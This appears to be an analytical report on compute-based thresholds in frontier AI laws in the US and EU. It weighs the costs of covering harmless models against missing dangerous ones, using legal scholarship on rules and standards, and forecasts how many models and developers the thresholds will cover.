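# Over- and under-inclusion costs of advance triggers in frontier AI regulation

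## What an advance trigger is and whom current laws cover

Frontier AI regulation consists of laws aimed at the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that train them. Most of these laws impose duties, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting incidents, once a developer or a model crosses a line that lawmakers fixed in advance, whether or not the model has hurt anyone. The line is usually an amount of computation used in training. Wherever lawmakers set it, some harmless models will fall above it and some dangerous ones below. Both errors do harm, and moving the line to reduce one tends to increase the other.

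Suppose a developer with $200 million in annual revenue plans to train a language model with 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) on 30 trillion tokens (fragments of words). Before the run starts, its lawyers need to know whether it will cross a legal threshold. To find out, they need to estimate training compute, the total computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations by a computer). A common rule of thumb is to multiply six by the number of parameters by the number of tokens, which gives 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP. This first stage would take about 104 days on 20,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 operations per second. The developer also plans a later stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers and would use half as much compute as the first stage. Together, the two stages would use 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP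 and cost about $150 million if a chip rents for $2 an hour.

Whether this run crosses a threshold depends on which training stages the law counts. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, notes that there is no agreed standard and that estimates typically include only the final run of pre-training, the first and largest stage. By that count, the developer's total stays below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's SB 53. But the statute's definitions, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, also include compute from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", which puts the developer 8 percent over. The developer is covered from the first day of training, because the definition includes anyone who has begun a run and "intends to use" that much compute. The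 European Union's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, which the run passes after about two weeks.

### Duties before harm, and the two errors

An advance trigger is a condition in a law that imposes duties on a developer before any harm has occurred. A compute threshold is an advance trigger set at an amount of training compute. Some laws add a revenue floor, an annual revenue below which a developer is exempt from some or all of the duties.

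Liability works in the opposite order. Someone suffers an injury and sues, and a court decides whether the developer must pay. Nobody has to list the dangerous models in advance, because the injury determines whom to sue. (*The Role of Compute Thresholds* suggests that courts might still treat compute as one sign that harm was foreseeable.) But liability is a weak tool against very large harms. The American state laws are aimed at single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, and a developer with $200 million in revenue could not pay the damages from one. With an advance trigger, the decision comes before anyone knows what the model can do, so the law has to rely on something observable.

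An advance trigger can lead to two kinds of error. Over-inclusion is covering a model or developer that does not pose the danger the rule targets, and under-inclusion is failing to cover one that does.

| | The model poses the danger | The model does not pose the danger |
|---|---|---|
| **The law covers it** | Correct coverage: the duties fall where they can reduce risk | Over-inclusion: the developer bears the cost of compliance and the public gains little safety |
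| **The law does not cover it** | Under-inclusion: the developer has no duty under this law to look for the danger or guard against it | Correct exemption: no duties, and no safety lost |

The columns depend on a law's purpose. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, finds that the American state bills focus on weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes committed with little human control and, in most cases, loss of control over the model. The EU regime adds societal risks such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. Covering a model that could manipulate voters but could not help anyone build a weapon would therefore be over-inclusive given California's purposes but correct given the EU's. The rows are also simplified, because several laws have a lighter and a heavier set of duties, and a developer can be subject to only one.

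Legislators chose compute because a developer can estimate it before training begins and a regulator can verify it afterwards. Frontier training is also so expensive that a high threshold leaves out small companies, universities and individual researchers.

The link between compute and danger is looser. More compute lowers a model's prediction error fairly smoothly, but practical abilities can arrive in jumps. When OpenAI was developing its 2020 language model GPT-3, early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance then rose well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the choice of metric. Either way, a legislator cannot tell from compute alone when a dangerous ability will appear. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* therefore recommends using the threshold as a filter that prompts closer scrutiny, with a mechanism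 for updating it.

### Six laws and their lines

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, contained the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. President Trump revoked the order on taking office, but state legislators kept its figure of 10^26 operations. California's legislature used it in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024 after a fight over the bill's effect on innovation, and again in the lighter SB 53, which he signed a year later. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, repeat SB 53's definition of a frontier model almost word for word. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act instead creates a class of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are subject to extra safety duties, and presumes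 that any model above 10^25 FLOP belongs to it.

| Law | Compute threshold | Cost or revenue floor | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | None | Report training activity, security measures and safety-test results to the federal government | None stated in the order | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
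| SB 1047 (California) | 10^26 operations; 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | Compute cost above $100 million; $10 million for fine-tuning | Safety protocol, ability to shut the model down, yearly outside audit, incident reports | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | $500 million annual revenue, for the heavier duties | All frontier developers: transparency report, incident reports within 15 days. Large ones: published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
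| RAISE Act (New York), as amended in March 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Close to SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement with the state | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Close to SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement and retain an independent auditor every year | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit duties from 2028 |
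| AI Act, Article 51 (EU) | 10^25 FLOP, all training stages | None | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; duties began in August 2025, and the Act dates the power to fine from August 2026 |

The two newest state laws are those of New York and Illinois. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The governor of Illinois signed that state's law on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, identifies the yearly independent audit as the notable difference from the California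 and New York laws. The Illinois penalty figures come from the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, an earlier version than the one the governor signed.

All three state laws set one threshold for compute and another for revenue. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The company in the example meets the first threshold but not the second. Before release, it would have to publish a report giving its website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. The report would not have to assess catastrophic risk. A company with $600 million in revenue that trained the same model would have to publish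 a full safety framework, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments.

Enforcement differs even more. The smaller developer must report critical safety incidents and must not make false statements about catastrophic risk, but the main civil-penalty clauses in New York and in the engrossed Illinois bill apply only to large frontier developers. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, Gluck's chart for the Future of Privacy Forum, describes California's clause the same way. Over-inclusion is therefore a small burden for a company below the floor. But if that company's model turns out to be dangerous, the public is not much better off than if the law had not covered it.

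New York's law shows how much the second test matters. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) recounts that the bill the legislature passed applied to models above 10^26 operations whose compute had cost more than $100 million. At $150 million, the example run would have met both conditions. The amendment replaced the spending test for large developers with California's revenue test, which moved the company to the lighter duties even though its model had not changed. It also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

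Other provisions adjust coverage at the edges:

- **Universities.** New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. Gluck finds no such exemption in SB 53.
- **Fine-tuning another company's model.** SB 1047 drew an explicit line, treating a covered model as a new one only if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations. The three enacted state laws instead count the original run together with later modifications. On one reading, a company that lightly modifies another firm's very large model becomes a frontier developer itself.
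- **Fees.** New York and Illinois charge large frontier developers a proportional share of what it costs the state to run the law. With few companies above the line, each pays more. New York adds $1,000 for every day that a disclosure statement is missing or false information in it stands uncorrected, under the section that Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* reproduces.

The EU has partial remedies for both over-inclusion and under-inclusion, and the state laws have no direct counterpart to either. The EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a rebuttable presumption, meaning that a model above it is covered unless its developer shows that it should not be. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges that the model poses a systemic risk. Both remedies require someone to examine the individual model, which a fixed threshold is meant to make unnecessary.

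### Federal law and preemption

No federal statute sets a comparable trigger or overrides the state ones. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Since then, the main attempts to preempt state laws, or displace them with federal law, have come from the executive branch and an agency. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, a March 2026 White House legislative framework, and a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July. None of these is a statute. According to CSIS, another executive order in June 2026 created only a voluntary arrangement for giving the government access to models before release.

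The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would keep the states' threshold and cover only developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. As introduced, it would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would replace this bar with a federal minimum, so that more protective state laws would survive, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported.

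Obernolte has not signed on to the changes. Trahan may go ahead without him when the Democrats take control of Congress in January, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). States are not waiting for Congress, and at a panel on 1 December the Utah Republican legislator Doug Fiefia criticised a three-year preemption provision in the federal proposal and said he would reintroduce his own bill on safety protocols and incident reports (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). By late November Trahan had not released the full text of her revision, so it is unclear whether a state law with a threshold below 10^26 would count as more protective and so remain in force.

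## How the costs of a misplaced line are calculated

If Congress lets states set a threshold below 10^26 operations, a legislature that wants one will have to judge whether the extra coverage is worth the cost. Legal scholars developed a method for such judgements decades ago, using examples such as the driving age and the retirement age of airline pilots. They estimate how often a line covers cases it should exclude and how often it misses cases it should cover, assign a cost to each error, and prefer the line with the lower total.

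### Why a precise rule errs in both directions

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, gives the example of a police officer told to ticket anyone driving faster than 55 miles per hour. This is a rule, so the officer only has to measure speed. An instruction to "ensure safe driving" would be a standard, and the officer would have to decide what it required on each road. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, defines the difference as whether the law's content is set before people act (a rule) or afterwards (a standard). A compute threshold is a rule, while a ban on "unreasonably dangerous" models would be a standard.

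Rules get some cases wrong because they generalise. A minimum driving age of 16 is meant to keep irresponsible people off the road, but some 15-year-olds would drive well and some adults drive badly. Officials still apply the age limit to both groups. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), Schauer considers this the mark of a rule, since an official who could waive the limit for any mature teenager would be applying the purpose directly. In a review of the book, Judith Wagner DeCew explains that Schauer does not regard over- and under-inclusive rules as defective, and that the counterexamples only raise the question of whether to keep the rule or revise it.

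The size of a rule's errors depends partly on its wording. Colin Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) examines an American regulation that barred commercial airline pilots from flying after 60. Diver supposes that the regulator wants a pilot to retire when the risk of an accident, multiplied by its consequences, exceeds the cost of finding and training a replacement. The regulator could ground everyone at 60, or ground anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". Or it could publish tables combining age, hours flown, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements, and ground anyone with a disqualifying combination.

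The age limit is the easiest to follow, but it grounds many safe pilots and may leave some unsafe ones flying. The wording about unreasonable risk matches the aim in principle, yet two officials could reach opposite decisions about the same pilot. The tables might sort pilots accurately but would be hard to use. Adding an exception for especially fit pilots doesn't help much, because someone must define "fit". Diver concludes that a clearer rule may replace errors of misapplication, where an official misjudges a case, with errors of misspecification, where the lawmaker drew the line in the wrong place. A vaguer law would have the opposite effect.

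Kaplow treats the simplicity of a law as a separate question from its timing. Diver's tables are as much a rule as the age limit, but they use many facts about a pilot instead of one. A frontier AI law could also use many facts, such as the number of users and scores on tests of dangerous abilities, and would probably sort models better than a law that used compute alone. But most of these facts do not exist before training. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept that risk estimates and capability tests are better proxies for danger, but still recommend compute for the first filter.

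Besides errors, Diver considers how the wording affects the number of people who comply, the cost of writing the rule and getting lawmakers to agree on it, and the cost of applying it. This list loosely follows *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (Ehrlich and Posner, 1974). Diver expects simple rules where officials handle a large volume of disputes, because each quick decision saves money, and more flexible criteria for licences, where cases are often rare and complicated and depend on predictions of future conduct. Deciding whether a frontier model is dangerous seems closer to licensing, so by some of these measures frontier AI is a poor candidate for a simple rule.

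Legislators still have reasons to prefer a rule, one of which is that legal advice costs less. *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms* (1997) points out that a lawyer can look up a rule in the legislative code, but has to study court decisions to predict how a judge will apply a standard. When advice is cheaper, people are more likely to find out in advance what the law requires and take sensible precautions. The developer planning a run of 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP could work out its status under a threshold before renting any chips, but would have no past cases to consult under a ban on unreasonably dangerous models.

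People who apply standards also make mistakes. An official who can depart from a rule whenever it seems wrong will correct some of the rule's errors and introduce others. Schauer asks whether it could be immoral to prefer a procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand to one that makes ten, even though someone could have decided each of the six correctly. He also accounts for the severity of mistakes, multiplying their frequency by the harm they do.

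Schauer's other main argument is that rules determine who has the power to decide. Under a ban on unreasonably dangerous models, the developer would be the first to judge the danger, and it would lose money if it found any. A compute threshold would only require the developer to calculate how much compute it had used.

Some laws keep the rule but let an official correct it. The EU's AI Act, for example, allows officials to exempt models above its line and designate models below it. Schauer suggests that people view these two kinds of correction differently. Admitting a guide dog to a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign seems a smaller step than using the sign to keep out bears and pigs. He says this intuition depends on a belief that officials do more harm by wrongly using their power than by wrongly failing to use it. Someone who worries mainly that officials will fail to prevent a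 catastrophe would believe the opposite.

### Putting numbers on the two errors

Schauer and Zeckhauser, in *Regulation by generalization* (2007), argue that a regulator should weigh the frequency and consequences of false negatives against those of false positives. For a frontier AI law, the comparison comes down to a short formula:

Total cost = (models covered × c) + (dangerous models missed × h)

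The compliance cost, c, is the money, staff time and delay involved in meeting a developer's duties for one model. The avoidable harm, h, is the size of a possible loss multiplied by how much the duties would reduce its probability. If a model has a 3 percent chance of causing a $1 billion loss and the duties would reduce that to 1 percent, h is $20 million. The calculation leaves out the remaining 1 percent because that risk would exist with or without the law.

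Suppose, hypothetically, that three models are dangerous, compliance costs c for each model covered, and each dangerous model missed causes harm h. A low threshold covers 20 models and misses one of the three, while a high threshold covers 8 and misses two. The total cost is 20c + h for the low threshold and 8c + 2h for the high one. The low threshold is therefore better if the harm avoided by catching one more dangerous model (h) exceeds the compliance costs of covering twelve more models (12c).

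Suppose each dangerous model could cause a loss of $1 billion. If compliance costs $1 million per model, h has to exceed $12 million, so the duty has to cut the probability of the loss by more than 1.2 percentage points. If compliance costs $30 million, h has to exceed $360 million, so the duty has to cut the probability by more than 36 percentage points. That is possible only if the model would have more than a 36 percent chance of causing the loss without the duty.

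The table compares the two lines with having no law, assuming the duty cuts the probability by 5 percentage points, which makes h $50 million.

| Invented example | No law | High line | Low line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Dangerous models missed | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total cost if c is $1 million | $150 million | $108 million | $70 million |
| Total cost if c is $30 million | $150 million | $340 million | $650 million |

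The lower threshold, 10^25, costs the least if developers' duties are light. If the duties are heavy, it costs more than 10^26, and both cost more than having no law. Which threshold is better therefore depends on what the law requires of developers above it.

The table holds h fixed, but heavy duties may also prevent more harm. If the $30 million duty cut the probability by 40 points, h would be $400 million, and the low line would cost slightly less than the high line, at $1 billion against $1.04 billion. The choice of line therefore depends on how much risk a duty removes per dollar spent on it, and even a nearly free duty does not justify a low line if it removes no risk.

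The laws look odd by this reasoning, because the EU has the lower threshold but imposes heavy duties on everyone above it, while California has a higher threshold and light duties for smaller companies. The EU's choice could still be right if its duties prevent much more harm. It could also be right because the AI Act targets more kinds of danger, so more of the models just above its threshold pose one of them.

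American law on carrying cash shows that a low line can work when the duty it triggers is light. Anyone who enters or leaves the country with more than $10,000 has to report it, although carrying the money is legal. The requirement rests on a statistical link. According to Schauer and Zeckhauser, people who travel with that much cash are substantially more likely than others to be laundering money or trafficking drugs. An honest traveller loses only a few minutes filling in a form, so the law can cover many honest travellers without doing them much harm. If customs officers confiscated everything above $10,000, the same line would be intolerable. The severe penalties, a fine of up to $250,000 and five years in prison, apply only to people who fail to report.

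Schauer and Zeckhauser also explain why an imprecise line is usually safe from constitutional challenge in the United States. In 1973 the Supreme Court struck down a University of Connecticut rule that charged students higher fees if they had lived outside the state in the year before they enrolled, because it gave students who had since become residents no chance to prove it. Within two years the Court abandoned this reasoning because almost all legislation classifies people imprecisely. Courts in Florida, Illinois and some other states have continued to overturn criminal laws on similar grounds. But a developer probably could not overturn a compute threshold just by proving that its own model is harmless.

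### Wrongful coverage and a negative test

In the invented example, 18 of the 20 models above the low line are harmless. Calling this a 90 percent error rate would be fair if the law made all 20 developers withhold their models, but it would be misleading if the law only made them run tests. Blood banks screen every donation, even though most are clean, because they can't tell in advance which ones are.

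Gillette observes in *Rules and Reversibility* that lawmakers adopt a rule believing it will advance their aim in a substantial majority of cases. Whether a compute threshold does so depends on the aim. If the aim is to restrain dangerous models, the low line advances it for two models in 20, but if the aim is to find out which models are dangerous, the line could advance it for nearly all of them.

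Coverage is wrongful when someone could have known without the test that the model was harmless. If a developer makes a trivial change to a model that passed every test last month, and the law requires it to repeat them all, the second round is over-inclusion. Coverage can also become wrongful later, if a model tests as safe and the developer still has to keep expensive restrictions in place. To avoid this, Heim and Koessler would let a threshold trigger notification, testing and even precautionary safeguards, as long as the developer could drop any safeguards that proved unnecessary. Some proposals build this sequence into the trigger itself, with a cheap screen first and heavier duties only for models that test as dangerous.

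A justified test still costs money, so the formula rightly includes c for every model above the line. Suppose that a test costs $1 million and that 3 of the 18 harmless models were already known to be harmless. Wrongful coverage then costs $3 million, and the other $15 million spent on harmless models is the cost of finding the two dangerous ones. A legislature might reasonably decide that this search is too expensive without concluding that the law covered the wrong companies.

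Tests can also fail. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that models trained at greater scale may have new abilities that evaluations do not detect. The formula counts a dangerous model that passes its test as covered, even though the public remains exposed. An unreliable test reduces the probability of harm by less, so h should be lower, which weakens the case for a low line.

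### Where the calculation breaks down

The most obvious difficulty is that nobody knows the probabilities. Heim and Koessler say the risk from models trained with different amounts of compute is highly uncertain. The break-even figures help a little, because a legislator only has to decide whether a duty would plausibly cut the risk by more than 1.2 percentage points. But an expert who puts the chance of disaster at 0.1 percent has to reject the low line, while one who puts it at 10 percent may well accept it. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to settle the disagreement.

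The number of dangerous models is just as uncertain. The example assumed that one of the twelve extra models was definitely dangerous. If there were only a one in four chance of that, the duty would have to cut the probability of loss by 4.8 points instead of 1.2. Evidence also accumulates unevenly, because a company can add up what it spent on compliance but there is no record of the harms that a duty prevented.

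Heim and Koessler claim that thresholds also give regulators a view of the risks, a benefit the formula leaves out. A cheap reporting duty could be worthwhile even if it prevented nothing in its first year, because the reports would help legislators place the next line. When the probabilities are unknown, this is a reason to start with light duties, but a much weaker reason to start with heavy ones, since most of what a regulator would learn comes from the reports and the tests.

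A different problem is that when the assumed loss is very large, the result depends almost entirely on a guess about its size. The $1 billion in the example is only the minimum property damage that the state laws treat as catastrophic. If the loss were $100 billion, the light duty in the example would only have to cut its probability by 0.012 points, and the heavy duty by 0.36. With a large enough assumed loss, the low line has the lower expected cost whatever the duties are.

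The formula also treats a one in a thousand chance of losing $1 trillion as equal to a certain loss of $1 billion. An insurer with many independent risks can reason this way because good and bad luck average out. A society cannot average out a loss from which it could not recover, so it might sensibly pay more than the expected loss to avoid it. Legislators have to judge for themselves how much more, but they should at least state the premium openly as an addition to h, because a premium hidden in an inflated probability is hard for others to check.

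Adding up harm model by model is also questionable when the danger is misuse. Suppose the low line covers two of the three dangerous models, and their developers block requests for help with weapons. A criminal can still use the third, and if it is equally capable and easy to obtain, covering the other two may prevent very little harm. The problem is smaller for accidents, because safeguards on one model reduce the chance that it causes an accident, whatever other developers do.

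The formula also leaves out losses to people who would have used the model. Diver counts the lost services of safe, experienced pilots as a cost of the age limit, and delaying or abandoning an AI model has a similar cost. If compliance delays each release by a month, and users of each model would have gained $20 million in that time, the cost per covered model is $21 million instead of $1 million. The cut in probability needed to justify the low line then rises from 1.2 to 25.2 percentage points.

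Developers have little reason to count this loss, because they collect only part of a model's value in fees. Diver notes a similar gap in American free-speech law, where courts are wary of overbroad rules partly because speech is often worth more to society than to the speaker. The gap is probably widest for models that developers give away. A rule, or uncertainty about it, can also have a chilling effect, leading people to give up research, investment or releases. Some of these people will be below the line, where c does not include them.

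Finally, the formula assumes that developers will train the same models wherever the line falls. Firms in other industries have stayed small to avoid legal duties, and a frontier developer could shrink a training run for the same reason. The company with the planned run of 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP could cut its reinforcement learning by 23 percent and finish just under the American threshold. The number of covered models would fall by one and the formula would show a saving of c, but whether anyone is better off would depend on what happens to the model.

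Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold is hard to evade in a harmful way, because a model trained with less compute is generally less capable and so less risky. The main loss is then to users, who get a weaker model. But Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A developer that used such methods to recover the lost ability would have a model as dangerous as one above the threshold, but fewer duties.

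A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research which found that better algorithms for language models had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to produce today would take about 10^25 in two and a half years, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise the threshold. Experience may show that models just above the line pose little risk, which would reduce h. Cheaper computing would bring smaller companies over the line, and they would find the same duties harder to bear. Society may also get better at withstanding attacks, or attackers may become more numerous and determined. Because some of these changes favor a higher threshold and others a lower one, a legislature cannot solve the problem by writing a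 schedule of lower thresholds into the law, and someone has to estimate c and h again.

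## How many models and developers the thresholds cover

The formula for the cost of a misplaced threshold starts with the number of models above it. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI models and their training compute, has the fullest public count for the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In November 2026 its list held 33 models, none later than mid-2025. Another 22 models are probably below the threshold, but the institute could not rule them out. Outsiders know of only two or three models above the American states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

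### How outsiders count

Epoch AI built the list by reviewing releases from seven companies with enough hardware for very large training runs, then searching leaderboards and download rankings for models from other developers. In this search, a model became a candidate if it at least matched the lowest score among the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra.

The next step was to estimate each candidate's training compute. This is simple multiplication if the developer discloses the number of parameters and tokens, or the number of chips and the length of the run. Only nine of the 33 estimates are rated high-precision, while fourteen are low-precision and ten are speculative.

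Where developers disclosed too little, the institute often estimated compute from test scores. It fitted a curve to the scores of models with known compute, then read off the compute that a given score implied. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent range of 1.1 to 5.0. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but its scores implied 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly placed it above the EU's threshold.

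The method is weakest for the newest models. Algorithms improve, so a recent model reaches a given score with less compute than the curve implies. Reasoning models, which do extra computation while answering, may not fit the curve, and the institute did not use the method for these models. It still included OpenAI's o1 and o3 because they probably build on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o and OpenAI had the necessary hardware.

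### Forecasts to 2030

Two forecasts from spring 2025 extend the count to future models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, start with the total compute available for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assume that 40 percent of it goes to training models that developers release, falling to 30 percent from 2027. The largest run usually takes 5 to 50 percent of that training compute, and this share determines how much compute the largest model uses.

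Kumar and Manning then divide the training compute among models of different sizes, following a pattern that held from 2017 to 2023. In that pattern, each size class received about ten times as much compute in total as the class of models a tenth the size. They divide the compute in each class by the size of its models to get the number of models. They run the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions to get their ranges.

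Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from the largest training run instead. It projects that run's size from spending on chips, performance per dollar and training time. It then estimates how many notable models will appear each year and how close in size their training runs will be to the largest. In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold and the number of notable models grows by 18 percent each year.

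| Date | Above 10^25 FLOP: Kumar and Manning, median (90% range) | Above 10^26 FLOP: Kumar and Manning, median (90% range) | Above 10^26 FLOP: Epoch AI, median (low and high scenarios) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| End of 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | about 30 (10–80) |
| End of 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| End of 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | not given |
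| End of 2029 | not given | not given | 235 (61–528) |

The forecasts are close for 2026 but diverge afterwards. For the end of 2027, Epoch's median is almost at the top of Kumar and Manning's range. Both forecasts use Epoch's database of notable models, so where they agree, they do not independently confirm each other.

In Kumar and Manning's median estimates, the number of models above 10^26 trails the number above 10^25 by about two years. They expect 24 models above the higher threshold at the end of 2026, compared with 23 above the lower one at the end of 2024. The same lag appears in the next two years. On these estimates, a threshold ten times higher delays the growth in coverage by about two years but does not prevent it.

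The number of covered models grows because the threshold stays fixed while training runs get larger. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In its database, Epoch AI calls a model "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The state laws use the same word for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a model can be a frontier model in law long after dozens of larger models have come out. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, predicted this growth in 2024 when it opposed SB 1047. Kumar and Manning find that a threshold tied to the largest training run so far would cover a steadier 14 to 16 new models a year.

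Kumar and Manning applied their forecasting method to 2020–2023 and found that every observed count fell within the 90 percent range. They call this considerable evidence, but it seems weaker than that because they had chosen their assumptions using data from the same years. The EU's threshold also provided little data to test the method against, since no model crossed it before 2023 and only four did that year.

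Kumar and Manning's forecast for the lower threshold was on course in mid-2025, when the data end. Epoch had identified 33 models by then, almost exactly halfway between the forecast's medians for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025.

Nobody can run the same check on the 10^26 threshold. The known models above it are xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 may be a third, but the estimate of its compute is speculative and ranges from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. The forecasts for the end of 2026 are 24 and about 30 models, so either they were far too high or outsiders don't know about most of the models above the threshold. The second seems more likely, because in September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run. A year of fivefold growth would have produced a run of 2.5 × 10^27.

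The number of models a law covers could also be higher or lower than these forecasts. Kumar and Manning's figures include models that developers never offer in the EU, and video generators that may not count as general-purpose. But they leave out companies that modify someone else's model, some of which may have duties of their own. Epoch counts only new training runs, so it treats DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built from V3, as one model.

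### From models to developers

The number of models is a poor guide to how many companies a law affects. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from 12 developers, and three of those developers made 19 of the models.

| Developer | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Largest model with a numerical estimate | Precision of that estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25 | Low |
| Google | 6 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10^25 | Low |
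| Anthropic | 5 | Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative |
| xAI | 2 | Grok-3, 4.6 × 10^26 | High |
| Meta | 2 | Llama 4 Behemoth, 5.2 × 10^25 | High, but preliminary |
| Zhipu | 2 | GLM-4-Plus, 3.6 × 10^25 | Low |
| Mistral | 2 | Mistral Large 2, 2.1 × 10^25 | Low |
| Inflection | 2 | Inflection-2, 1.0 × 10^25 | High |
| ByteDance | 1 | Doubao-pro, 2.5 × 10^25 | High |
| Nvidia | 1 | Nemotron-4 340B, 1.8 × 10^25 | High |
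| Aramco | 1 | Metabrain, 1.1 × 10^25 | Low |
| Huawei | 1 | Pangu Ultra, 1.1 × 10^25 | High |

Compliance costs depend on the number of developers as well as the number of models, because a company can write one safety framework and use it for several models. If the number of models doubles while the number of developers stays the same, total compliance costs will probably less than double.

When SB 53 was before California's legislature in 2025, its supporters could name only OpenAI and xAI as developers publicly known to meet its conditions, which then included a revenue floor of $100 million. OpenAI's place on the list was uncertain. Epoch's training compute estimate for GPT-4.5, the largest OpenAI model with an estimate, is below the 10^26 threshold, though an error of average size would be enough to put the model above it. The legislature later raised the revenue floor to $500 million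 to address opposition concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

By late 2026 the thresholds probably covered about five developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an advocacy group's comparison of AI companies, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. This evidence is indirect because a company can publish a framework without being legally required to. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with such policies, including Cohere, Magic and Naver, and the policies began as voluntary commitments.

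The evidence is firmer for a few companies. Anthropic published a framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and describes itself as a frontier developer. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) gives OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of the large developers that must register in New York. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia are also on METR's list and have far more than $500 million in revenue, so each would join the group if it trained a model above 10^26, and the group would grow to eight if all three did.

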